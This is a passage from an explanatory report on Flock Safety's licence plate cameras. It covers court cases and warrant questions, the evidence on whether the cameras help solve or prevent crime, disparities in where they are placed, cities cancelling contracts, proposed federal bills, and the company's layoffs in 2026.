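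San Jose has 474 Flock cameras in about 180 square miles, or 2.6 per square mile, close to Norfolk's 2.7. But San Jose's records were much more extensive because the city kept license plate reads for a year. In March 2026 the council cut this to 30 days and banned cameras near places of worship, abortion clinics and some other sensitive sites, CAIR reports. The change made the city's position easier to defend while the case was pending.

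KALW's *Santa Clara court will decide if Flock suit proceeds* (2026) announced a hearing for 6 August on whether the case could continue. KTVU's *Judge issues tentative ruling in San Jose ALPR suit* reported that the judge's tentative ruling sided with San Jose, which had argued that its plate readers are legally no different from standard surveillance cameras. In California, a tentative ruling is a draft that the judge may change after hearing the lawyers.

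Three residents filed a separate federal suit in April 2026, seeking to represent every San Jose resident whose car the cameras photographed after 15 April 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Tan v. City of San Jose* lists the case as ongoing.

### Pedestrians and drones

The plate reader rulings don't settle what police may do with Flock's other products, such as the Condor camera, which can follow a person on foot. Davis ruled as he did partly because Norfolk's cameras photograph vehicles and don't follow anyone who gets out.

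The closest precedents for a fixed video camera involve police cameras on utility poles, and they conflict. In 2021 the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that police did not need a warrant to film the outside of a man's home for about 18 months. Reason (2025) reports that the highest courts of Colorado and South Dakota have required a warrant to film a home for months, because the footage reveals when people come and go. These cases apply almost directly to a Condor with a clear view of somebody's front door.

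Filming a shopping street is easier to justify. In the Baltimore case, the Fourth Circuit accepted that people know security cameras may film them in the city. But if an officer uses FreeForm to find the same person on one camera after another, the result starts to look like the record that court condemned. Police could argue that a search for clothing finds only scattered images, and stops working once the person changes clothes. No court seems to have published a ruling on this kind of search.

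For drones, the older cases favour police. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), officers in a plane at 1,000 feet saw marijuana growing in a fenced yard, and the Supreme Court held that they did not need a warrant. It reached the same result in *Florida v. Riley* (1989) for a helicopter at 400 feet, the height at which Flock's drones usually fly.

In both cases the officers relied on their own eyesight, but a drone's zoom lens can show police much more from the same height. Alaska's highest court drew this distinction in 2024, when it ruled that the state constitution requires police to get a warrant before photographing a property from a plane with a powerful zoom lens.

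In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police searched a house when they used a thermal imager to measure heat coming from it. An officer can use a drone's thermal camera to look for a missing hiker in a field without a warrant, but would need one to point it at a house, except in an emergency. However, the Court limited its rule to devices that the public doesn't generally use, and anyone can now buy a thermal drone.

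How long the drone stays may also matter. A ten-minute flight to an emergency call is much like the helicopter visit. A drone that returned to the same neighbourhood every day and kept its video would be closer to the Baltimore planes.

### What a warrant rule would change

Police most often object that warrants take time. An officer has to put the evidence in writing, swear to it and wait for a judge, while a Flock search takes seconds. Smalley reports that experts expect the records to be significantly less useful to police if longer searches need a warrant.

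Police may search without a warrant in an emergency, when they need to protect someone from imminent harm, chase a fleeing suspect or stop the destruction of evidence. The Supreme Court repeated in *Carpenter* that this exception covers location records. If searching Flock's records required a warrant, officers could still look for a kidnapped child's car at once. A judge could later ask whether the emergency was real, but nobody had to show that there was one before the sheriff's office in Johnson County searched 83,000 cameras.

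Police probably wouldn't need a warrant for hot list alerts either. An alert that a stolen car has just passed a camera reveals one sighting, and *Knotts* still allows police to observe a car on a public road.

A warrant rule is hardest to apply early in an investigation, when detectives often search plate records to find out who might have committed a crime. A warrant would require good evidence before they look. If they have a plate number and a witness, they can usually get one. If they have only a description, the search may return dozens of innocent people's cars, and a judge would have to decide whether the warrant is specific enough. The Fourth Circuit now faces that question about the geofence warrant in *Chatrie*. In August 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi rejected warrants for data from every phone near a cell tower because they didn't name a suspect.

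A warrant requirement might not have stopped the search in the Brown University shooting. Police knew the crime, the area, and the make, colour and state of the car, and they could also have argued that a gunman at large was an emergency. It would have stopped the search in *Kyle*, since no judge would issue a warrant to search a month of someone's travels because of an unsignalled lane change. An officer who wanted to track his former girlfriend would also have trouble justifying the search to a judge.

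The number of searches is a bigger obstacle to a warrant rule than emergencies are. If each of San Jose's roughly 15,000 daily searches needed a warrant application that took half an hour, the applications would take 7,500 hours every day. Police would have to give up most of these searches. Supporters could reply that many were never necessary, but the rule would also end quick checks that have helped solve crimes.

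A compromise would be to let police search recent records freely and require a warrant for older ones. With a 24-hour limit, an officer without a warrant would find two or three records of the average car, instead of the about 69 collected over 30 days. The officer could still search for a robber who had just driven off, but would need a warrant to trace someone's movements over a month.

State legislatures could adopt such a limit more easily than courts, because the Supreme Court refused in *Chatrie* to exempt short searches of phone data. They would have to write the rule to count an officer's earlier searches for a car as well as the age of the records. Otherwise, an officer who looked up the same car every morning for 30 days could collect a full month of records without ever searching one more than a day old.

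## Evidence on crime solved and on whom the cameras affect most

How much a warrant rule would hinder police depends on how much the records help them now. Police can name serious crimes they solved with Flock's cameras, but those cases don't show how many crimes would have gone unsolved without the cameras, or whether the cameras prevent any.

### Crimes that police credit to the cameras

The Brown University shooting is probably the best example of Flock's cameras helping to solve a crime. Police said Flock was a primary tool in locating the suspect, according to The Marshall Project.

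Flock described another murder case in a presentation to Houston's city council. In November 2023, police in Beverly Hills arrested a man over four killings in the Los Angeles area, three of them of homeless men. Police had a description of his vehicle, and Flock says its cameras led to the arrest.

Most reported successes are more routine. The City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?* reports that in 2025 Flock helped the North Carolina city's police clear 134 cases, 92 of them by arrest, and recover 87 stolen vehicles. According to Kurrant, Oakland police linked 232 arrests and 68 recovered guns to Flock between July 2024 and November 2025.

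These tallies include every case in which Flock helped. If a detective uses Flock to find a stolen car that a patrol officer would have spotted the next day, the case still counts as a success.

### How Flock arrived at one million investigations

Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) claims that the company's technology supported more than one million investigations and incidents in 2025 and helped solve 20% of cleared cases in the places that use it. Both figures are based on survey responses from nearly 700 police agencies.

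Flock based the 20% figure on 307 agencies' estimates of the share of crimes they had solved with its help. It weighted each estimate by the agency's crime and clearance figures in FBI data, then extrapolated to all its customers.

Flock reached the one million figure by starting with national crime data for 2024 and adjusting them for an assumed fall in 2025. It estimated that just over 40% of crime happens in its customers' areas and applied the 20% figure to the cleared cases there. It then added cases in which the cameras only supplied a lead, help for neighbouring departments, and other outcomes such as finding missing people. In a footnote, Flock calls the results "directional estimates rather than audited totals".

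About 14% of Flock's 5,000 police customers answered the survey, and departments that like the product probably replied at a higher rate. Flock checked that the sample matched its customers by population size, but that doesn't rule out this bias.

Raleigh's figures also make one million look high. If Flock's customers serve 40% of the US population, one million cases a year would be about one for every 136 people. Raleigh has about half a million residents, so its share would be nearly 3,700 cases a year, but its police counted 176 leads in 2025. Raleigh may have fewer cameras than other cities or may not record all the help it gets, but these explanations would have to account for a roughly twentyfold difference.

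In an earlier study, published in February 2024, Flock Safety claimed that it was "instrumental in solving 10 percent of reported crime in the U.S." That study also relied on a customer survey, which the company ran from April to June 2023. Koebler (2024) reports in *Let's Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime* that Johnny Nhan, one of the two academics who oversaw the study, later said he "would have done things much differently". Nhan had found police departments' records too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis. The newer survey depends on similar records, and on estimates where departments kept none.

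### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Flock has also claimed that its cameras cut residential burglaries by 80% in San Marino, a wealthy town in Los Angeles County. Farivar and Brewster (2024) found in a Forbes investigation that the town had seven burglaries between January and May 2021, down from 32 in the same months of 2020. But the drop was brief, and they found that burglaries had risen slightly overall and serious crime had hardly changed.

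With numbers this small, one gang of burglars can account for much of the total, and the count drops when the gang moves on. Towns also tend to buy cameras after an unusually bad period, when crime is likely to fall anyway, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose a town averages 20 burglaries a year and installs cameras after a year with 32. If the next year is average, burglaries fall by 38% even if the cameras do nothing.

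The effects of other changes can also be mistaken for the effect of cameras. In 2024 the City of San Francisco announced "early results" from its new camera technology and reported that property crime had fallen by a third. But GrowSF's *Car Break-Ins Fall 88% From 2017 Peak* (2026), an analysis by a local advocacy group, dates the sharp drop in car break-ins to September 2023, before the cameras arrived. The city had just launched an operation against organised crews and the market for stolen goods.

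Thefts from vehicles fell by 78% in San Francisco between 2022 and 2025, but by only 37% across California. Something local probably contributed to the city's larger drop, though these figures can't separate the effect of the police operation from that of the cameras that followed.

Critics of Flock can make the same mistake. Auto Buzz Today's *Denver Shuts Down Flock Cameras, Auto Theft Declines* (2026) reports that car thefts in Denver kept falling after the city switched its cameras off. But thefts had been falling since 2023, a year before the cameras arrived, and might have fallen faster if the cameras had stayed on.

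### What controlled studies found

The most reliable way to measure the effect is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which places get the technology. The two strongest trials are more than a decade old and tested licence plate readers on patrol cars, not fixed cameras.

Lum, Hibdon and colleagues assigned patrols with license plate readers to 15 of 30 high-crime areas in two neighbouring jurisdictions and found no detectable effect on car theft (*License Plate Reader (LPR) Police Patrols in Crime Hot Spots*, 2011).

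In Mesa, Arizona, police who used license plate readers checked eight to ten times as many plates as officers who checked by hand, and recovered twice as many stolen vehicles, according to *Combating Auto Theft in Arizona* (Taylor, Koper and Woods, 2011). Car theft didn't fall on the routes they patrolled with the readers, but it fell for about two weeks on routes where the same unit checked plates by hand.

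Small trials can miss some deterrence. In *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers*, Carr suggests that criminals may notice police catching more people without knowing that cameras are the reason. If so, thieves might also become more cautious in the comparison areas, which would hide the effect.

Studies of fixed cameras have had to use weaker designs. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police cleared more car theft and robbery cases after installing nearly 100 fixed readers, but Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* explains that the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance once researchers accounted for differences between cases.

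In Atlantic City, New Jersey, police put license plate readers on every road in and out. Shjarback and Sarkos (2025), in *An Evaluation of a Major Expansion in Automated License Plate Reader Technology*, found that shootings, car thefts and property crime fell afterwards, but violent crime as a whole did not. However, the city launched another crime-fighting programme in the same month, and the study had no comparison city.

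The best evidence on fixed cameras so far is a 2026 working paper by the criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams. They compared 216 police agencies that installed Flock cameras between 2017 and 2023 with agencies that didn't. In City Journal, they describe the comparison group as 1,800 agencies in the same population range, while West (2026), in *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft*, counts 3,108 agencies without Flock. The typical Flock agency started with six cameras and had 23 after a year. Flock supplied the installation dates but did not fund the research, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026).

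The basic idea of such a study is to subtract the change in places without cameras from the change in places with them:

$$\text{effect}=(A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}})-(B_{\text{after}}-B_{\text{before}})$$

Here *A* is the average number of thefts in places that got cameras and *B* is the average in places that didn't. If thefts fall from 100 to 80 in the first group and from 100 to 90 in the second, the estimated effect is 10 fewer thefts. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the cameras.

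| Outcome in the first year | Estimated change | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle thefts | Down 11% | Thefts were already falling faster than in the comparison agencies in the four months before |
| Vehicle thefts relative to other property crime | Down 5.2% | Earlier trends were fairly similar |
| Arrests per vehicle theft | Up 15.9% | The rise began three months before |
| Recovery time for recovered vehicles | Down 0.28 days, or just under seven hours | No improvement across all stolen vehicles |

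West works for the Institute for Justice, which is suing over Flock cameras, but he takes these complications from the paper's own results. Mourtgos and Adams acknowledge the early rise in arrests and note that departments often buy cameras as part of a wider push against car theft. Thefts stayed down for the whole year, which they see as a sign that the cameras were responsible. That is reasonable, but a sustained police campaign could also have kept thefts down.

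The 5.2% estimate is more credible than the 11% because it isn't affected by a general drop in property crime. The two figures imply that other property crime also fell by about 6% (0.89/0.948 ≈ 0.94), although that drop wasn't statistically significant. If the cameras caused some of that drop, the 5.2% understates their effect on car theft.

Flock states in its summary that arrests rose by 15.9%, but that is the increase in arrests per theft. If thefts also fell by 11%, the number of arrests rose by only about 3%. At the 2023 national arrest rate of 8.2%, a department with 1,000 thefts would make 82 arrests. With the cameras, it would have 890 thefts and make about 85 arrests.

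Thefts fell most in places where car theft had been worst. The cameras may help most there because there are more stolen cars to find, but regression to the mean could produce the same pattern.

The National Policing Institute's *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Automated License Plate Readers* describes a project that 93 agencies in 27 states had agreed to join. The project ended in June 2024, but the institute lists no publications from it. *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the technology's effect depends heavily on how a department uses it, so averages across many departments can hide large differences.

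### What Oakland's hit rate shows

Oakland's 293 cameras produced 1,099,837 hot list alerts in 2025, according to Backfire News. The cameras made 638 million plate reads, so 0.17% of reads triggered an alert. About 620,000 of the alerts, or roughly 0.1% of reads, were for stolen vehicles or plates.

A low hit rate doesn't prove that the cameras are useless. Police aren't looking for most cars, so the rate would be low even if the cameras spotted every stolen car in the city. The rate also leaves out reads that match nothing at the time but help detectives later, as in the Brown University case.

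A high hit rate wouldn't prove the cameras are useful. One stolen car can set off an alert at every camera it passes, some alerts are false, and officers can't respond to all of them. In Piedmont, a small city next to Oakland, fewer than 0.3% of hits became investigative leads, according to the Independent Institute's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2021).

The hit rate also depends on whether it is calculated per vehicle or per plate read. In late 2025 the Oakland Police Department reported 92,964 hits and about 1.45 million vehicles over 30 days, which works out to 6.4%, or 37 times the rate per read. The department apparently counts each vehicle once, however many times the cameras read its plate.

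Arrests are more informative. Oakland's 232 arrests over 17 months average about 14 a month, or roughly one for every 6,700 alerts. Officers also ran 1,672 searches in that 30-day period, about 120 for each arrest. Some arrests probably began with an alert and others with a search, so neither ratio measures how well alerts or searches work on their own.

The hit rate does show that police collect data mostly about people they aren't looking for, since more than 99.8% of Oakland's reads matched no hot list. The city could measure the alerts' benefit with a trial. Its officers already leave some stolen-vehicle alerts switched off, so the department could choose at random which ones to turn on and compare how many cars it recovers with alerts on and off.

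### Where the cameras are and whom police stop

In November 2025 a federal judge in Virginia unsealed the locations of 614 Flock cameras in Hampton Roads, the coastal region that includes Norfolk. Keener, Finn and Baird (2026), in *Surveillance Inequality*, compared these locations with neighbourhood racial makeup and poverty rates and found that mostly Black and high-poverty neighbourhoods had a disproportionate share of the cameras. Atlanta Black Star's *Black Communities Are Being Watched More by Flock Cameras* reports that the study, by professors at Christopher Newport University, found nearly four times as much Flock surveillance in Black neighbourhoods as in white ones.

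This is good evidence of an unequal burden, but it doesn't show why the cameras are there. Police say they put cameras where crime prevention is most needed, and Norfolk also chose busy intersections and motorway ramps. To test for bias, researchers would need to compare neighbourhoods with similar traffic and crime. If Black neighbourhoods had four times as many cameras but only twice as many car thefts, theft alone wouldn't explain the difference.

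Drug arrests partly reflect where police already patrol, so using them to measure crime could make a biased pattern look justified. Car theft is a better measure because owners have a strong reason to report it, if only to claim insurance.

A camera on a main road also photographs many people who live elsewhere. A better measure of the burden would be how often the cameras record residents of each neighbourhood, wherever they drive. Even if crime fully explained where the cameras are placed, people recorded more often would still be more exposed to false alerts and to officers who misuse the records.

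In Oak Park, Illinois, activists have counted, by race, the drivers whom police stopped after Flock alerts. The village's population is a poor benchmark for those counts because Oak Park borders Chicago and many drivers there live elsewhere. The counts should be compared with the racial makeup of the drivers whose cars set off alerts.

If police stopped Black drivers after a larger share of alerts than other drivers in similar cases, that would suggest bias in officers' decisions. If they responded to everyone's alerts equally, a racial gap could still come from the hot list, misread plates or the cameras' locations. Comparing how often police released drivers of each race because of a data error would show whether the system's mistakes affect some groups more. Officers can often give a warning instead of a citation, so citation rates would need to be compared among drivers stopped for the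 same reason.

If the cameras reduce car theft, neighbourhoods with more of them may also benefit more. The 2026 study can't show whether this happens because it compared whole police agencies, not neighbourhoods within a city.

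## Cancelled contracts, new laws and the company's losses

Local officials have had to decide whether to use Flock's cameras without good evidence of how much crime they prevent. Most customers have kept them, but by the end of August 2026 at least 214 cities and counties had ended or suspended their contracts. Members of Congress from both parties want to restrict the cameras. In December, Flock announced it was laying off more than a quarter of its remaining staff.

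### How a city gets out

The easiest way for a city to stop using Flock is to let its contract run out, though the cameras can keep recording until the last day. The city council in Columbus, Ohio, is letting its contract end on 25 December, according to a local headline in DeFlock The USA's *Surveillance Daily* (2026), a campaign group's news digest.

Whether a council can leave sooner depends on its contract. Some fixed agreements may still contain Flock's February 2026 terms, which made leaving harder even for a council that refused to fund the cameras.

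Flock also owns the cameras, so a city that wants them gone can't treat them as its own property. Lincoln Park, a suburb of Detroit, covered the cameras with black plastic bags while the council considered what to do. The Axios report *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) includes a photograph of the bags from 3 October. The bags block the cameras' view immediately, and the city can remove them if the council decides to keep the system.

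Officials don't always know about every camera. In *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*, Smalley (2026) reports that officials in St. Lucie County, Florida, discovered 14 Flock cameras without county permits. She also points to earlier cases of unauthorised cameras, including one in Dayton, Minnesota. A city that ends its contract therefore also needs to check its streets for cameras, and may still find some that belong to shops or homeowners' associations.

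A city council may not have the only say over a Flock contract. West Hollywood, California, renewed its contract unchanged despite angry public meetings. The city relies on the county sheriff for policing, and a lawyer told Gioino that this may have made council members reluctant to remove a tool that deputies used. Denver's council voted to end the city's relationship with Flock, but the mayor then negotiated a free six-month extension that didn't need council approval.

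Some opponents haven't waited for a vote, and people have vandalised or destroyed plate readers in at least 36 states.

### Los Angeles and Denver

Los Angeles police announced in July 2026 that they would not renew their Flock contract, in a dispute over who owns the data and what happens to it after collection. The department's inspector general had found that one agreement let Flock use material "for any purpose in Flock's sole discretion" and that Flock was to keep all data for five years. The department then drafted a clause that would stop any supplier from using the city's data to train AI.

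*Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department was still negotiating with Flock in early September, though some headlines had treated the break as final. The city's police commissioners have also voted to require public input and their own approval for any new plate reader contract. That rule may matter more than which company the city chooses, because it applies to every company.

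Smalley's article also blames Flock for the 161 false stolen-car alerts in Los Angeles, but those came from Axon's cameras.

Axon is also the company Denver chose when it dropped Flock in February 2026. Axios reports that the new system comes with rules on how long the city keeps data and what it shares with federal authorities.

### How many places have left

The published counts of cancelled contracts differ because they cover different periods and use different definitions of cancellation. The longest list is the *Flock Termination Tracker* by Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland. It includes suspended contracts as well as those that customers ended or didn't renew, and it usually dates each case by the vote or announcement, not by when the cameras were turned off. Gioino cites a count by the San Francisco Standard, and *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against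 AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) cites one by the ACLU.

| Period | Who counted | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to May 2026 | San Francisco Standard | 82 contracts in 28 states | Terminated contracts |
| Reported in June 2026 | Count relayed by TechSpot | 53 municipalities in 20 states | Places that rejected or deactivated the cameras |
| Year to July 2026 | ACLU | More than 55 localities | Ended contracts |
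| 2021 to late August 2026 | Secure Justice | 214 cities and counties | Terminated, suspended or unrenewed contracts |

Ninety of the 214 departures came in August 2026, about four times as many as in July, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). Secure Justice's director put the total for 2026 at 165, which leaves 49 for the previous five years. The San Francisco Standard's figures imply a similar number, 43, for roughly the same period.

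Flock says it is still growing. A spokesperson told reporters in August that new city partnerships had outnumbered "nonrenewals" by about ten to one in 2026. If "nonrenewals" included all 165 departures counted by Secure Justice, Flock would have signed about 1,650 new cities in eight months, a large gain for a company that says more than 5,000 communities use its products. Flock probably counts fewer departures than Secure Justice does, perhaps by leaving out suspensions and contracts that cities ended early. Flock didn't disclose how many customers it had added, so outsiders can't check the ratio.

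Counting customers also gives a village with three cameras the same weight as Los Angeles. But the 214 departures are only about 4% of 5,000 communities. The sudden rise in departures in August is more worrying for Flock than the total.

Opposition has also spread to conservative areas. Lago Vista, a Texas community that Donald Trump won by 20 points in 2024, voted unanimously to end its contract. On 28 August the state's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. His order came just before the Texas Tribune reported that one agency had taken $30 million from a car insurance tax to pay for them. Three days later Florida's transport department banned plate readers of every make from state highways.

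Neither decision stops a city from paying for cameras on its own streets. But El Paso and several smaller places in Texas ended their contracts after Abbott's order, and several Florida sheriffs dropped Flock after Governor Ron DeSantis criticised plate readers.

Austin ended its contract with Flock in June 2025. In May 2026, its mayor, Kirk Watson, said the technology could have helped police find three suspects in a citywide shooting spree sooner.

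### What a new supplier changes

Centers (2026) reports in *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* that Tempe, Arizona, shut off all 33 of its Flock readers in August and won't replace them. Other places have ended their Flock contracts but signed with a competitor.

Switching to another vendor takes a city's cameras out of Flock's shared network. Officers in other states can no longer search them through national lookup, and local police lose access to other towns' Flock cameras. If enough cities leave, the network becomes less useful to those that remain. A city can also negotiate better data terms in its new contract, as Denver did on retention and sharing.

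But replacement cameras from another company still photograph every passing car, and officers can still misuse the records, as Michael McSherry did in Pennsylvania with a plate reader made by one of Flock's competitors. Outdated hot lists also cause false alerts, whichever company made the camera.

Much of what Denver gained came from its new rules rather than Axon's equipment. Flock already lets customers choose their retention period and sharing settings, so a city could adopt stricter rules without switching vendors. Los Angeles had a better reason to look for another vendor because it objected to the contract itself, which it couldn't fix by changing settings.

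### What state laws would have prevented

No federal law deals specifically with how police use plate readers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026), which calls the state rules a "patchwork". Those rules fall into several types, and each type would have helped in some of the known cases but not others.

**Retention limits** restrict how far back an officer can search. The Oklahoma deputy who found more than 50 sightings of Melisa Kyle's car would have found perhaps 17 under a 10-day limit and about 35 under Virginia's 21-day limit.

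A limit on how long the system keeps records does much less to stop someone like Sheriff Oppedyk in Idaho, who reportedly searched several times a day and so could see each new record before the system deleted it. Short limits may not hinder police much, since Flock's own analysis found that officers run over 90% of searches without a full plate within a week. That figure excludes searches for a known plate, which may go back further.

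**Bans on outside sharing**, such as Virginia's, work best against searches by distant agencies. After the reports of immigration and abortion searches in 2025, Flock stopped outside agencies from searching cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia, according to *Lawmakers Introduce Multiple Laws to Curb Flock After 404 Media Coverage* (Cox, 2026). If those blocks had been in place earlier, the Texas officer looking for a woman who had had an abortion couldn't have searched cameras in those three states, but he could still have searched the ones in Texas.

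Such a ban is hard to enforce against local officers who search on behalf of federal agents. It also does little for most stalking victims, because an officer like Steffman, who worked near Marci Bakely's home, doesn't need cameras in another state.

Mandatory audits could have caught officers who searched for one plate hundreds of times. But Steffman and Nygaard were police chiefs, so an outside auditor would have had a better chance of catching them than their own departments would.

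**Laws that specifically criminalize misuse** make it easier to charge an officer after he is caught. Idaho has no such law, but even with one, prosecutors would have had to disprove Oppedyk's claim that he was testing the system. Prosecutors elsewhere have used general laws, with very uneven results. A specific law could set a clearer penalty, but it would have prevented the first search only if the officer expected someone to notice.

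### The Ban Flock Act and its rivals

Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Ban Flock Act on 2 October 2026. The bill would bar federal agencies from using plate readers of any make or data that plate readers collect, according to Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act* (2026). It would also let people sue the federal government for violating their rights with the cameras.

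The bill would put pressure on cities through their funding, without directly banning cameras that cities or private customers use. According to *Progressives and Republicans Introduce Competing Bills to Rein In Flock Cameras* (Ludwig, 2026), no federal money could be used to buy plate readers. State and local governments could keep receiving assistance from several federal departments, including Justice, Transportation and Housing, only if they had a law or policy against using the cameras.

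Under that condition, a city that bought cameras with its own money could still lose federal funding for roads and housing. If Ludwig's description is exact, even a town without cameras would need to adopt a policy against them. The bill exempts toll cameras and would let Congress allow a specific police use later, with safeguards such as deleting the data after 48 hours.

Senator Josh Hawley's Stop Flock Abuse Act would let police keep the cameras but require written approval for each search, regular audits by supervisors and deletion of data after ten days, except for active investigations. It would also ban face recognition in plate reader networks. The approval rule might have stopped Morales, who searched while off duty, but a police chief like Steffman might have approved his own searches. If each approval took a minute, approving San Jose's 15,000 daily searches would take 250 hours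 a day.

Another part of Hawley's bill would shield driver data from public records requests, so strangers couldn't use them to see where a driver has been. But if it also covered the plates in audit logs, it could prevent people from finding out that an officer had searched for them. Several victims found this out through Have I Been Flocked.

A third bill, the Flock-Off Act, would cut off federal money for AI plate readers and biometric cameras, with exceptions for tolls and for certain cameras within a mile of the northern or southern border. The cosponsors listed by Representative Burlison include the conservative Lauren Boebert and the progressive Ro Khanna.

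By 10 November, members of Congress were backing at least nine bills on the subject, according to Focal News' *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026). None of these three had become law by early December. Smalley reported in October that it was unclear whether congressional leaders would make time for a vote by the end of the year. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

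### Slower growth and two rounds of cuts

Investors valued Flock at $8.4 billion in April 2026, according to Primack, or $8.3 billion, according to Gioino. Either figure is about 17 times the company's annual recurring revenue of roughly $500 million, a price that makes sense only if investors expect rapid growth.

In October Flock offered employees voluntary buyouts, which reduced its staff of about 1,600 by 18%. On 2 December it announced layoffs of 28% of those who remained. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) cites a notice to Georgia labour officials that lists 391 job cuts out of 1,409 employees. An 18% cut from 1,600 would have left only about 1,310, so the starting figure may have been rough, or some people who took buyouts may still have been on the payroll. Either way, Flock now has around 1,000 employees, nearly 40% fewer than before October.

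*Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech* (DiRienzo, 2026) reports that the company said it laid off staff to manage costs after slower growth in 2026. Flock had already cut spending on software, travel and events. In an email to staff, Langley and his co-founder Paige Todd called the past year "the most challenging we've faced" and said some of the problems were specific to Flock, but they didn't name misuse by police as a cause.

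Lost contracts alone probably don't explain cuts this large. If each of the 214 places that left by August had 20 cameras at Flock's early price of $2,500 a year, the lost revenue would be about $10.7 million, or 2% of Flock's total revenue. Even with 50 cameras each, it would be only about 5%. Flock's explanation is plausible, but the backlash could still be the main reason for the slower growth if it discouraged new customers or kept existing ones from buying more.

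Flock plans to release a product to combat plate reader misuse within weeks, but hasn't specified how it will work. The company also expects to rely more on drones. ABC News reports that the drone business will become an independent brand with its own engineers, but Primack reports that Flock is merging the drone team into a broader technology group. In the email obtained by Cox (2026, *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff*), the founders promised to explain at a staff meeting how they intend to "accelerate growth in 2027".
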